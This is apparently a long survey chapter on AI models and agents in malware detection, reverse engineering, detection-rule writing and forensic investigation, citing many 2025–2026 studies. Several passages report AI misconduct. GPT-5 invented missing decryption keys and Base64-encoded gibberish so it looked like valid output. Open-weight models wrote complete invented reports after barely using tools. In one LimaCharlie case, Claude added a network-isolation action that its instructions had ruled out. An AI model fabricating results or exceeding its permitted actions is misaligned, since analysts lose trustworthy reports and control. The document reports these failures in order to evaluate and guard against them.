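Chawla and Prasad (2026), in *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro decompiled code from 120 malicious and 28 clean programs. It flagged 71 of the malicious programs and four of the clean ones, which is a precision of 95% but a false alarm rate of 14%. After extra training on the task, it flagged 101 malicious programs and six clean ones. On older files from 2017, a conventional machine-learning classifier was right 98.5% of the time and Gemini 80.1%.

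A model can also score well because of clues unrelated to a program's behaviour. Choi tested six models on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs. When asked directly for a verdict on the Windows programs, they found 77% to 99% of the malware and wrongly flagged 0.3% to 18.5% of the clean files. A simple classifier that used only the processor type, file size and three other superficial features did about as well as the models did on average. In Choi's collection, 88% of the 32-bit Windows programs for Intel-type processors were malicious, compared with 14% of the 64-bit ones.

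In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) removed many such clues before testing. They studied models that return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. When asked only whether a program was malware, one of these models found just 8.8% of the malicious files, with a false-positive rate of 1.2%. Asking it 32 questions about specific behaviours and training a classifier to combine the answers raised that to 57.9% at about the same false-positive rate. Their full system, S1Mal, which also uses the model's internal representation of the file, found 93.5% with a false-positive rate of 1.45%. A statistical classifier that used facts extracted from the same files, but no language model, found 88.2% with a false-positive rate of 1.9%, so adding the language model gave a modest improvement.

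An organisation can also choose how many false alarms to accept by changing the threshold on S1Mal's score. At a stricter threshold, S1Mal found 59% of the malware with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If 1,000 of 100,000 files were malicious, it would find about 590 of them and raise 99 false alarms, compared with 935 and 1,435 at the looser threshold. The stricter result is less certain because it rests on only six false alarms and Basciano and colleagues chose the threshold using the test results themselves.

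The last column of the table applies the formula to each test.

| Test | Malicious share in test | Recall | False-positive rate | Calculated precision if 1% are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Ire, public drivers | about 54% (calculated) | 83% | 2% | 30% |
| Project Ire, hard files | about 55% (calculated) | 26% | 4% | 6% |
| Chawla and Prasad, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 59% | 14% | 4% |
| Choi, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Windows | 50% | 99% | 18.5% | 5% |
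| Choi, Qwen3.5-397B, Windows | 50% | 97% | 0.3% | 74% |
| Basciano and colleagues, looser threshold | 43% | 93.5% | 1.45% | 39% |
| Basciano and colleagues, stricter threshold | 43% | 59% | 0.1% | 86% |

Each test used different files, so the rows can't be read as a ranking. Qwen's 74% precision is based on a single false alarm among 297 clean programs, and its true precision at that share of malicious files could plausibly be as low as a third.

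The choice of decompiler also affects the result. *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification* (Efe and Raina, 2026) tested five of the cheaper models on the same 100 small programs, decompiled with Ghidra, with another decompiler called RetDec, or with both. GPT-5.4-mini's F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 72% with Ghidra, 61% with RetDec and 80% with both. Using both helped four of the five models, mostly because they missed less malware. Adding a second decompiler is therefore an easy way to improve classification, but it is not an independent check.

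### Searching for a hidden backdoor

Malicious code is harder to detect when someone has added only a few lines of it to a legitimate program. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such programs, BinaryAudit, for the software company Quesma and described it in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*. They added backdoors to open-source network servers, compiled the servers and removed the function names. An agent with Ghidra and another free analysis tool, Radare2, had to find each backdoor and, in most of these tasks, give the address of the function containing it. The backdoors were simple enough that a skilled person could find them relatively easily.

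In February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of them. Models also reported non-existent problems in 28% of tests on clean programs. Grabowski and colleagues say a practical detector would need a false-positive rate below 0.001%, because most software is safe.

Some failures happened after the agent had found the right code. In one server, Opus 4.6 found a function that passed a command to the system shell, but it assumed this was a normal feature and never checked where the command came from. The command came from a network message that any attacker could send. Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake and reported that a server executed the text of one of its settings, when the source code showed that the server only read that setting as a number.

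Quesma's benchmark results page, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, covers 33 tasks and 26 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found 49% of the backdoors but raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs. GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest reasoning setting, found 46% with no false alarms, which makes it the better choice for most purposes. The page lists none of the current leading models, so these scores may understate what agents can do now.

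GPT-5.2-Codex's record of no false alarms rests on little data. Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6* lists eight clean-program tasks and about three runs of each. If GPT-5.2-Codex had the same number of runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 12%. Opus 4.6 was right in about 75% of its runs on clean programs, but it never passed one of the two clean tasks based on Dropbear, a remote-login server, and passed the other only a third of the time. An agent's alarms can therefore mean very little on some programs even when its average is much better. Opus 4.6's runs took 45 minutes and cost just over four dollars on average, which is reasonable for one suspicious server but not for every file on a disk.

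### Using a verdict

These error rates are good enough to rank a queue. In the example with 1% malware, about one in 16 files that Ire flagged would be malicious, compared with one in 100 overall. An analyst who starts with the flagged files will find malware much sooner, as long as the other files stay in the queue.

A verdict can also support a decision to block a file, if an analyst confirms the evidence first. Even among Microsoft's hard files, more than half of which were malicious, about one in nine flagged files was benign. Blocking a legitimate driver or server program could stop people working. Other evidence can make a block easier to justify. For example, the accounts-office program contacts an address that another victim has reported, so it is much more likely to be malicious than a random file.

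The same rates do not justify clearing a file as safe. By the same calculation, a file that Ire did not flag among Microsoft's hard files still had about a 49% chance of being malicious, compared with 55% before the analysis. If 1% of the files were malicious, the chance for an unflagged file would fall only to about 0.8%.

Files that the system fails to process need even more caution. In Choi's study, 11 files caused errors in every model because their extracted text was too large, and all 11 were malicious. If the agent finds nothing wrong with the accounts-office program, or cannot finish reading it, the responder should keep the computer isolated and examine what the program does.

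## Working out what a malware sample does

If the accounts-office program is malicious, the company can block it, but to clean up, the responder also needs to know how the program restarts, which addresses it contacts, what it can steal and what traces it leaves on other computers. Analysts usually first identify the file's format, then remove any packing, decompile the code, name the important functions, recover hidden text and settings, and compare their findings with what the program does when run in isolation. Then they write detection rules, which are patterns that security software looks for in the activity of every computer it monitors.

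Researchers have published little about agents that analyse malware. About 5% of the papers that Nie and colleagues reviewed concern reverse engineering, and only one paper covers analysing malware's behaviour. Most measurements therefore come from small puzzle programs with known answers. Most detailed accounts of real malware come from security companies, and each account tends to cover a single sample.

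### Identifying the file

*Threat Hunting to Detection Engineering, Part 2* (Luft, 2026) describes a complete analysis by Claude, from an unknown file to tested detection rules. The sample was a Windows file from Malware Bazaar, a public malware collection. Luft co-founded LimaCharlie, which sells the security platform Claude used, so the account is partly a product demonstration.

Claude identified the 15.5-megabyte file as a self-extracting archive that silently unpacks four files and starts three of them. One is a script that secretly launches PowerShell, Windows' built-in scripting tool, to run a second script that opens a web address. Another is a packed program. The third expands to 883 megabytes but contains only about 2.4 megabytes of code. Claude interpreted the padding as an attempt to exceed antivirus scanners' size limits.

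Agents are well suited to this step because it relies mostly on ordinary tools and an analyst can repeat every command. The analyst still has to separate the file's contents from the agent's interpretation of them. For example, Claude suggested that the author was South Asian because one script contained comments in Hindi or Urdu, but the author could have copied the script or added the comments to mislead investigators.

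A mistake at this step usually leads to an omission in the agent's report. If the agent overlooks an archive inside the archive, the report won't mention the files it contains. The analyst should therefore check that the report accounts for every file the tools extracted.

### Removing the packing

XLoader, a program that steals information and loads other malware, is much harder to analyse. Its functions stay encrypted until just before they run, and it checks for virtual machines and analysis tools, so a recorded run may reveal very little. *Beating XLoader at Speed* (Bukhteyev, 2025) explains how the security company Check Point analysed version 8.0 with GPT-5, and gives the prompts and the time for most steps. Few accounts are this open about what the analyst did. The review *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025) lists poor reporting of human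 involvement as one of the field's main gaps.

For most of the work, Bukhteyev exported everything IDA Pro, a commercial decompiler, had extracted from the sample, and GPT-5 studied the export in ChatGPT, where it could also write and run scripts. To read values that exist only while the program runs, GPT-5 used MCP to control a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program and displays its memory.

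The first prompt was only for an initial analysis and a short report. In just under nine minutes, GPT-5 recognised the RC4 encryption method, concluded that the sample contained packed code and suggested that it resembled XLoader. It then found that the program decrypts its main code in two rounds with different keys, and used the debugger to capture both keys and a piece of the decrypted code. Next it worked out how the program calculates the keys and checked its calculation against the captured values. This work took about 40 minutes of the model's time and produced a script that unpacks the sample without running it.

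The captured values made the work easy to verify, because a wrong key would have produced different bytes. But the script relied on patterns specific to this sample and failed on other versions of XLoader. An analyst has to decide whether a script for one sample is enough or whether the team also needs a tool that works on the next version, which takes far more human work.

The unpacked program still contained encrypted functions. GPT-5 found 90 routines that decrypt them and decrypted one function correctly, but it could not find a general way to locate one component of the keys, which XLoader's developers had scattered through the code. Bukhteyev corrected the decryption script by hand. GPT-5 also missed a second encryption scheme until Bukhteyev pointed out that some functions lacked the normal opening instructions. Check Point had decrypted 101 functions after solving three schemes.

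Bukhteyev concludes that the model reduced days of work to hours. The timed steps add up to about two hours and 40 minutes, but they exclude decrypting those functions, which took longest and which Bukhteyev could not time accurately. Nobody analysed the same sample without a model for comparison. The account is good evidence that a model can take over much of the mechanical work, but it does not support any particular estimate of the time saved.

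Obfuscation is probably a bigger obstacle than most tests suggest. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (Radey, West and Fawaz, 2026) reviews existing systems and finds that many studies leave out obfuscated programs. It cites a test in which two common techniques, rearranging a program's steps and adding false branches, each cut the success rate of decompilation by more than 70%. That test used older models trained specifically for decompilation, so the figure is a poor estimate for current agents. Some obfuscation now targets agents directly. SentinelLABS's *The Latest Threat Research and Intelligence* describes an open-source tool that does this. The tool slowed analysis but did not stop it, and its traps can serve as detection signatures.

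### Reading and naming functions

After unpacking, the analyst may have hundreds of functions with meaningless names. An agent can read them, suggest descriptive names and add comments. In Check Point's set-up, every name GPT-5 suggested began with "ai_", so analysts could tell the model's names from their own. This is worth copying because names influence all later work. In one new session, Bukhteyev told the model to rely on the existing comments, so it did not have to analyse the same functions again. If one of those comments had been wrong, the model would have built on the error. The analyst therefore has to decide which names and comments are reliable enough to reuse.

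A model can also give different answers in separate sessions. XLoader hides its calls to Windows functions, and GPT-5 identified one routine for decrypting them in the first session and a different one in the second. Both routines exist, so each answer was correct but incomplete. Asking the same question again in a new session is an easy way to find such gaps.

Other errors come from the decompiler. SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine* reports that analyses with a single tool contained decompiler mistakes, code that never runs and invented capabilities. To address this, SentinelOne runs four agents in sequence, each with a different analysis tool, and each has to verify or reject the previous one's claims. This should catch errors specific to one decompiler, but it protects less against misleading text in the file itself, which several tools can repeat, as Santos-Grueiro's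 tests showed.

The best evidence on how well agents understand code comes from *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026). The study tested nine models on two small programs, one with a custom network protocol and one that manages encrypted files. Each model analysed each program five times with IDA Pro but could not run it. An automated grader scored the write-ups on seven points of understanding. People checked 200 of the grader's judgements and found 94.5% of them correct.

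The human scores came from *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study in which 48 people analysed the same programs. For each program, the comparison group was the ten people who gained the most points for the time they spent.

| Analyst | Network protocol (out of 7) | File manager (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
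| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The statistical test ruled out the possibility that GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or Kimi K3 scored more than one point below the best people on either program. The models averaged about 11 minutes per program, while the best people took 75 minutes on the protocol and 47 on the file manager. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, but running it locally requires data-centre hardware. The programs and their source code were public before some of the models finished training, so memory may have helped. Both programs are also small, and the results don't show how the models would do on something like XLoader.

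People can also use a model as an assistant. In the earlier study, Basque and colleagues found that a model's help roughly doubled how fast novices understood a program, bringing them to the level of experts, while experts gained almost nothing. Responders with little training in reverse engineering therefore have the most to gain from a model, but they are also the least able to notice when it is wrong.

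Doria and colleagues found that strong agents work very differently from people. The agents and the best people looked at a similar share of each program's functions, but 77% to 86% of people's function views were of code they had already seen, compared with 6% to 8% for the agents. The people also renamed functions and added comments as they went. The agents had tools for this but never used them, apparently relying on their context window to keep track. An analyst who takes over from such an agent gets a report but no annotated code, so it makes sense to ask the agent for names and comments from the start.

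The worst failures were easy to detect from the log. The model scored zero in 17 of the 90 runs, and in 12 of those it made no more than two useful tool calls before writing a complete but invented report. Only open-weight models did this. Such a report can look convincing by itself, so the analyst should check how many functions the agent opened.

### Finding out why an agent failed

An agent may fail because it misunderstands the code, mishandles its tools or runs out of room in its context window. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Reveree*. They tested nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 88 challenges from hacking contests, in which the solver has to recover a secret text from a program. They divided the work into eight stages and recorded which ones each run reached. They used fixed rules to judge the mechanical stages, and a language model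 that could not see the outcome to judge the stages that require comprehension. The judging model agreed with a human expert on 53 of 60 decisions.

Of 852 failed runs, half ended because the agent had spent its budget, a quarter because it gave up and 19% because it reached the limit on planning rounds. Tool errors ended only 4%. The agents seemed to be short of resources, but giving them more rarely helped. Raising the budget from three to five dollars per challenge turned 14% of Claude Opus 4.7's 28 failures into successes. Other changes, such as telling an agent not to give up, did the same for 10% to 15%. Each configuration had only one attempt at each challenge, so some of these successes may have been luck on a second try.

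On the 61 harder challenges, the agent worked out the program's relevant branches equally often in successful and failed runs. But it recognised the program's main algorithm in 76% of successful runs and only 46% of failed ones, and it worked out what conditions a correct input had to meet in 49% of successful runs and only 19% of failed ones. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the main limit is comprehension.

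An analyst can often see this happening. Successful runs moved from reading code to writing a script to test an idea, while failed runs kept repeating commands and reanalysing the whole program. The best people in Doria and colleagues' comparison reread constantly, so rereading is a warning sign only when it produces no new name, test or script. At that point a hint from the analyst is likely to help more than a bigger budget, as Bukhteyev's remark about the missing opening instructions did.

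Benkraouda and colleagues also found that newer and larger models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 solved 49% of the challenges and the older GPT-5 solved 55%, but with one attempt per challenge, that difference could be chance. Memorised answers also make the scores harder to interpret. Opus 4.7 produced the exact secret for two of the 27 easier challenges (7.4%) when given only their descriptions, without the programs. A model analysing malware could similarly recognise a well-known family and fill in details from older versions.

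*CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) tests agents by having them produce a password, file or key generator and checking whether the original program accepts it, because a written explanation can hide a misunderstanding. On 12 purpose-built programs, GPT-5.5 solved 11, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven and Kimi K2 solved five. On eight public puzzles, they solved three, two and one respectively. The agents could submit three answers per task, but no second or third answer succeeded after the first had failed.

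Some agents in this test found the right code and then kept exploring until their five minutes ran out. Others wrote a key generator that worked for the example in front of them but not for new names. David and Gervais note that the benchmark does not test malware analysis, and five minutes is very short for real work. A responder can still use their method by testing an agent's decoder on a second sample that the agent has not seen.

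Context length caused few of the failures in these small tests. In Doria and colleagues' comparison, no model filled more than about 14% of its context window on average. Real programs are often larger. The same researchers decompiled 4,000 of them and measured their length in tokens, the word fragments that models process. The complete code of 1.9% of the Linux system programs and 39.1% of the Windows applications was too long for a million-token window. Assembly was roughly twice as long as decompiled code. If a program does not fit, the agent has to choose which functions to read, and its report should list the ones it did not read.

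Weak tool use can hide a model's ability to understand code. When Doria and colleagues put the entire decompiled program into the prompt, instead of making models request functions one by one, open-weight models gained an average of 2.7 points on the network protocol. Gemma 4, which can run on a single graphics processor, rose from 3.2 to 6.8 and matched the best people. No model made a similar jump to that level on the file manager, and the leading hosted models showed no clear gain on either program. A laboratory with a modest local model should therefore try giving it the full code of a small sample before concluding that the model is too weak.

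### Recovering hidden text and settings

Malware settings often contain the most useful indicators, such as the addresses of command-and-control servers. GPT-5 took about 20 minutes to work out how the XLoader malware encrypts its strings and to write a script that decrypted 175 of them. Of these, 64 were domain names with further layers of encryption, and decrypting the first 16 took another 48 minutes.

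GPT-5 needed help twice to decrypt the domain names. The program sets two of the necessary values in distant parts of the code, and the model could not find either. Each time, it reported which value was missing, and Bukhteyev found it by hand. The model then decrypted the names correctly.

In earlier attempts, GPT-5 had sometimes invented keys it could not find instead of reporting that they were missing. When a wrong key produced gibberish, the model applied Base64, an encoding that turns any data into ordinary letters and digits, so that the result looked like text. Bukhteyev responded with stricter instructions that required the model to quote the code behind every value, label anything else as unproven and correct the underlying error whenever a check failed.

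An analyst at the security company G DATA (2026) describes researchers who regularly paste disguised code into a chatbot and treat the answer as fact, even though they know the model may have made parts of it up. Even when the model writes a decoder, as Zeltser recommends, the analyst should check the decoder's output against something the model did not produce. In the accounts-office case, the firewall log contains one address that the program contacts. A decoder that recovers this address from the file is probably right. If it finds other addresses but not this one, the analyst should look for a mistake or a second set of settings.

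Even a correctly decoded address may not belong to the intruder, because XLoader hides its real servers among dozens of decoys. Blocking the whole list could cut employees off from legitimate sites. The analyst can first search the company's network logs to see which of the addresses the infected computers contacted.

### Running the sample

Running a sample in isolation can confirm what its code suggests, but this creates new problems when an AI agent does the analysis. Radey and colleagues found that several existing systems let the model execute any command, which is risky when a hostile program can influence the model. They also expect malware to use strict time limits to exploit agents' slowness, since a model may take many seconds to choose its next step. Samples written for unusual devices may not run properly in a simulated machine.

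In LimaCharlie's exercise, Claude built the test machine, a Windows server in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Claude gave the server no public address or stored cloud credentials, and blocked its access to private networks. The setup took about 30 minutes. Luft checked the result and then had Claude save a snapshot.

The server could still open connections to the internet, because Luft wanted to observe the malware's traffic. The analyst has to decide whether observing that traffic is worth the risks of an open connection.

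The packed program contained the location of MSBuild, a legitimate Microsoft tool for building software, and Claude had suspected that the malware would misuse it. The run confirmed that the program started MSBuild, but gave no good evidence for Claude's further suggestion that the malware would replace MSBuild's code in memory.

The run did not show the expected visit to a web address because the script was supposed to open the address in a browser, and the server had no default browser. An analyst who relied on the recording alone might have concluded that this sample never contacts the address. When a run lacks behaviour that the code clearly contains, the analyst should first ask whether the test machine differs from the victim's computer.

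### Writing and testing detection rules

Claude wrote eight detection rules for the sample before anyone had run it. The rules were for LimaCharlie's platform, which uses a sensor on each computer to record events such as new processes and network lookups. Four of the rules fired during the sample's first run.

| What the rule should detect | Why it did not fire | Change |
|---|---|---|
| PowerShell opening a web address | The address was inside a script and did not appear in the recorded command | Detect PowerShell running a script from a temporary or user folder with options that hide it or bypass restrictions |
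| An unusual program starting MSBuild | The rule ignored everything in the Windows folder, and the malware was in a temporary folder there | Ignore only specific system folders |
| A lookup of the malware's domain name | The server had no default browser, so no lookup took place | None; a manual lookup triggered the rule |
| The packed program | The rule used a data field that does not exist | Detect the beginning of the program's original file name |

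Only the first of these failures is a typical weakness of rules based on static analysis. Claude had understood the script correctly but had not anticipated how the sensor would record it. Claude had also invented a data field, which a check against the platform's list of fields could have caught without using any malware.

The MSBuild failure may have depended on how the test was run. Remote commands on a server often run under a system account, whose temporary folder is inside the Windows folder. On an employee's computer, the malware would more likely unpack itself into the employee's temporary folder, where the original rule might have worked. The revised rule is still better because it covers both cases.

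Claude replayed the revised rules against the events from the first run, restored the snapshot and ran the malware again. All eight rules fired, seven on the malware and the domain rule on the manual lookup, so the second run did not show that the domain rule would catch this sample without that lookup. The exercise took roughly 90 minutes and cost 36 cents in cloud fees, besides Luft's Claude subscription.

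Luft repeated the exercise with the same sample and prompts, and no two runs produced identical output, so the initial result of four out of eight is not a general failure rate. The exercise does show that plausible rules can fail even on the sample they describe, and that an agent can find and fix most of the faults with little effort.

The exercise does not show whether the rules would catch other variants, because Claude revised them using the same file that served as the final test. A new version with different file names, another packer and a new domain would probably evade the rules that rely on those features. The rules for hidden PowerShell scripts and unusual uses of MSBuild are more likely to keep working. To find out, the analyst would have to run several related samples that Claude had not seen when it wrote the rules.

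Luft also did not measure false alarms, and lists a trial on a limited number of computers as a possible next step. The missing measurement matters most for the broadened PowerShell rule, because some installers and administrators' scripts behave the same way as the malware. A company can replay the rule against its own past activity. If the rule never fires in *n* computer-days, the true rate is probably below about 3/*n* per computer per day, with 95% confidence. If it never fires on 500 computers over 20 days, or 10,000 computer-days, there could still be up to about 0.15 false alarms a day across the company, or about one a week. That would be acceptable for an alert, but not for a rule that automatically disconnects a computer.

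Agents may add such automatic actions without permission. In a separate workshop, LimaCharlie showed a case where Claude wrote a rule that cut the affected computer off from the network, although the instructions had ruled this out. A person should therefore read the response part of every rule as well as the detection part. The platform could also reject any agent-written rule that does more than raise an alert.

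Microsoft's *CTI-REALM*, an open-source benchmark, tests agents more systematically on writing rules for Linux and cloud systems and scores them against known answers. Its tasks start from published threat reports, so they do not measure the errors an agent makes when it has to analyse the malware first.

In the accounts-office case, before relying on the new rules to block anything, the responder can use them to search recorded activity for the program's hash, address and restart setting, which may reveal other infected computers. A hash match is strong evidence that the same file was on a computer, while a match on behaviour alone, such as a hidden PowerShell script, is a reason to examine that computer more closely.

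## Reconstructing an intrusion from logs, disks and memory

The responder in the accounts-office case searches with the new rules and gets a list of computers where the program has run. The company still needs to know how the intruder moved between them, whose passwords they used and what they took. The evidence is spread across the firewall log, the file server's log, the disk and memory images and several other records, each of which covers only part of the intrusion. Forensic reconstruction combines these records into a dated account with evidence for every step.

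Agents now find most of the relevant records and answer many narrow questions about them correctly. They are much less reliable at combining the records into an account of the intrusion, and a single mistake at this stage can change the whole account while leaving it just as convincing.

### Building a timeline

The responder first collects records from every source that might cover the period of the intrusion, before the computers overwrite them. The responder also needs to note where each record came from, such as a file and line number, because later steps convert and rearrange the records.

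Next, the responder has to reconcile the clocks. One system may record local time and another Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and some clocks are wrong. Responders usually convert every time to UTC, correct known errors and keep the original value alongside the corrected one. Even then, if one clock is accurate to within *a* seconds and another to within *b* seconds, the order of two events is certain only when their corrected times differ by more than *a* + *b* seconds. For example, if both clocks are accurate to within two seconds, events recorded three seconds apart could have happened in either order.

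Timeline errors occur even in planned exercises. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found that the official timeline for a public collection of simulated-attack logs often differed from the logs by seconds. They had to search around each reported time for other matching details, such as a file name, process number, network address or username. Forensic software can also misinterpret a stored time. Lyu's talk *AI Can Write the Report. But Can It Validate the Evidence?* (2026) examined whether an agent would simply trust the software's output in a mobile-phone case with this problem.

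The responder then links events that share an account, a process or an address. These links can be wrong because several people may know a password, operating systems reuse process numbers and networks reassign addresses. A link is stronger when several identifiers match. For a process, the responder should match the computer and the start time as well as the process number.

When the linked events suggest an explanation, the responder should write down the alternatives before looking for more support. A login at three in the morning with an accountant's password could be the intruder, the accountant working late or an automatic backup that uses the accountant's account. Logs from previous nights would help distinguish these explanations, because a backup should appear in them too, whereas more records of the same login would fit all three. The responder should also state a level of confidence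 for each claim separately, since the time of a login may be certain while who logged in is a guess.

### How one wrong link creates a false story

Suppose the company's local time is one hour ahead of UTC. The address server, which assigns each computer a temporary network address, records times in UTC, and the other systems record local time. An agent sorts five records by the times written in them.

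| Recorded time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 01:10 | Address server | Gives 10.0.0.23 to the warehouse laptop |
| 02:30 | Address server | Gives 10.0.0.23 to the accounts computer |
| 02:55 | Accounts computer | The malicious program opens a command prompt |
| 03:02 | File server | Accepts the accountant's password from 10.0.0.23 |
| 03:05 | File server | Sends the payroll folder to 10.0.0.23 |

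The agent reports that the intruder opened a command prompt on the accounts computer, logged in to the file server seven minutes later and took the payroll folder. This explanation accounts for every record and fits what the responder already believed.

It is also wrong, because the address server's entries are 02:10 and 03:30 in local time. The warehouse laptop therefore had the address at the time of the login, and the accounts computer received it 25 minutes after the payroll folder had gone. All five records are genuine and the agent quoted them accurately, but it linked the address to the wrong computer. The company would clean the two computers it knows about and leave the laptop alone. A session at Blue Team Con (2026), a conference for defenders, warned that an organisation could clean up after an imaginary intrusion in this way while the real one continues.

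The corrected timeline does not prove that the intruder controlled the laptop. An employee may have been using it, or someone may have manually given another computer the same address. A memory image of the laptop and the network equipment's connection records could help determine which happened. Until those are examined, the responder can report with high confidence that the login came from an address assigned to the warehouse laptop, and with moderate confidence that an intruder was using that laptop. How the intruder got the password remains unknown.

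### Testing agents on whole investigations

Early tests mostly measured knowledge. DFIR-Metric (2025) used questions and hacking-contest tasks, and Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) object in *SIR-Bench* that such tests don't show whether a model can investigate. Researchers have since given agents evidence and tools to investigate with.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIABench, which includes 25 scenarios from websites that train junior analysts. An AI agent receives files such as network recordings, memory images, malware and phishing emails, and answers 229 questions in total, using command-line tools and installing new ones if needed. Jajodia and colleagues reworded the descriptions and renamed the files to make memorised answers less useful. They also removed assumptions from the questions. For example, the agent has to establish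 whether a port scan took place before naming the computer responsible.

| Model | Scenarios fully solved, of 25 | Average share of questions solved | Wrong answers | Gave up or ran out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 82% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 71% | 24% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 58% | 19% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1 | 49% | 43% | 8% |
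| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 42% | 36% | 26% |
| o3-mini | 1 | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 33% | 46% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0 | 23% | 43% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 17% | 40% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 7% | 23% | 71% |

The share of questions solved is an average over scenarios and the failure rates are averages over questions, so the rows do not add up to exactly 100%.

The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 82% of the questions correctly but got everything right in fewer than a third of the scenarios. Each scenario has about nine questions, so a model with an independent 82% chance on each would get them all right in about one scenario in six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than that because its errors clustered in some of the scenarios. The number of complete solutions matters more to a responder, because one wrong answer can leave a computer off the cleanup list.

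The two strongest models rarely gave up, and most of their failures were wrong answers, which are harder to notice than an unfinished investigation. The most common cause was an earlier failure. For example, an agent that could not extract a malicious PDF from a network recording also failed the later questions about that PDF. Weaker models often stopped at the obvious clue and chose the address that sent the most traffic, for instance, while stronger ones looked for the pattern of connections typical of a scan.

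Results also varied with the kind of question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question about the intruder's initial scanning, but only 71% of those about how the intruder got in and 74% about how they avoided detection. It answered a third of the questions on the single hard memory-image scenario, and GPT-5 answered about a quarter.

The agent's design made a large difference. Taking questions one at a time instead of all together raised GPT-5's score on network recordings from 75% to 88%. Summarising long tool outputs raised its score on memory images from 65% to 76%, but slightly lowered its score on malware, where the outputs are short and a summary can lose details. Two older models scored fairly consistently across repeated runs, but they did not always use the same commands, and one bad command could change the final answer.

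GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions correctly on four challenges published after its training data ended, so memorised solutions probably do not explain the results. A more serious limitation is that SIABench supplies the questions and assumes that all the evidence is intact. In the accounts-office case, the agent would have to work out for itself that the crucial question is which computer had the address at 03:02. *SecRespond* (2026) comes closer to this because it requires a full intrusion report from a disk snapshot.

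### From an alert to the evidence behind it

SIABench also includes 135 network alerts, of which 55 concern real attacks and 80 are false alarms. Jajodia and colleagues tested four of the models on them. GPT-5 recognised 52 of the attacks and dismissed all 80 false alarms, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 54 attacks and dismissed 73 false alarms. These are excellent results, but 80 false alarms are too few to establish a very low error rate. GPT-5 could still mistake almost 4% of false alarms for attacks. At that rate, if only 1% of a company's alerts were real, only about a fifth of the alerts GPT-5 flagged as attacks would be real.

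An agent can reach the correct verdict on an alert without investigating it. Begimher and colleagues use the term "alert parroting" for when an agent repeats the alert in its own words and finds nothing new. Blackard (2026) evaluated forensic agents for the SANS Institute, a security training organization, and similarly notes in *From Alert to Evidence* that investigations usually need more than a static summary.

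Begimher and colleagues at Amazon Web Services used test cloud accounts to replay 129 patterns from real incidents, and varied the patterns to make 794 cases. For each case, security engineers listed what a thorough investigation should find and marked the findings that were absent from the alert. If an alert reported stolen credentials, for example, the new findings might be the other accounts the intruder entered and the files they copied.

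Amazon's own agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms, but it made only 41.9% of the new findings expected in the real attacks. An automatic comparison of wording decided which findings matched, so the agent may not have been credited for some it phrased differently. Even so, an agent can evidently recognise an attack and miss much of what the intruder did. Amazon's agent did worst on alerts about malicious files, dismissing fewer than half of the false ones. Begimher and colleagues attribute this to a lack of records from inside the affected machines, which a better model would not fix.

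Anand and colleagues found another weakness when they gave five models detailed logs of program activity on Windows and Linux computers. GPT-5 found all seven thefts of data, with three false alarms, but only two of the 24 cases in which an intruder moved from one computer to another. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 12 of those 24 cases but also raised 41 false alarms. The agent in the invented log also got movement between computers wrong, and these results suggest that a responder should check it by hand.

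Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms that at least four models shared. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on the names of programs, scripts or tasks, and in 17 they cited a suspicious sequence of events. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, flagged a scheduled task called "clear_logs", which the creators of the data had labelled harmless. Four of the 19, such as a change to spam settings, were ambiguous without knowledge of the organisation. A responder can often settle these quickly by asking the administrator.

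### Finding the steps and putting them in order

*CyberSleuth* (Fumero, Huang and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) tests an agent on a more contained task, investigating a single attack on a website from recorded traffic. The agent has to name the attacked service, match the exact flaw to its entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, decide whether the attack succeeded and write a report. One component summarises the traffic, another searches the web, and a main agent combines the results.

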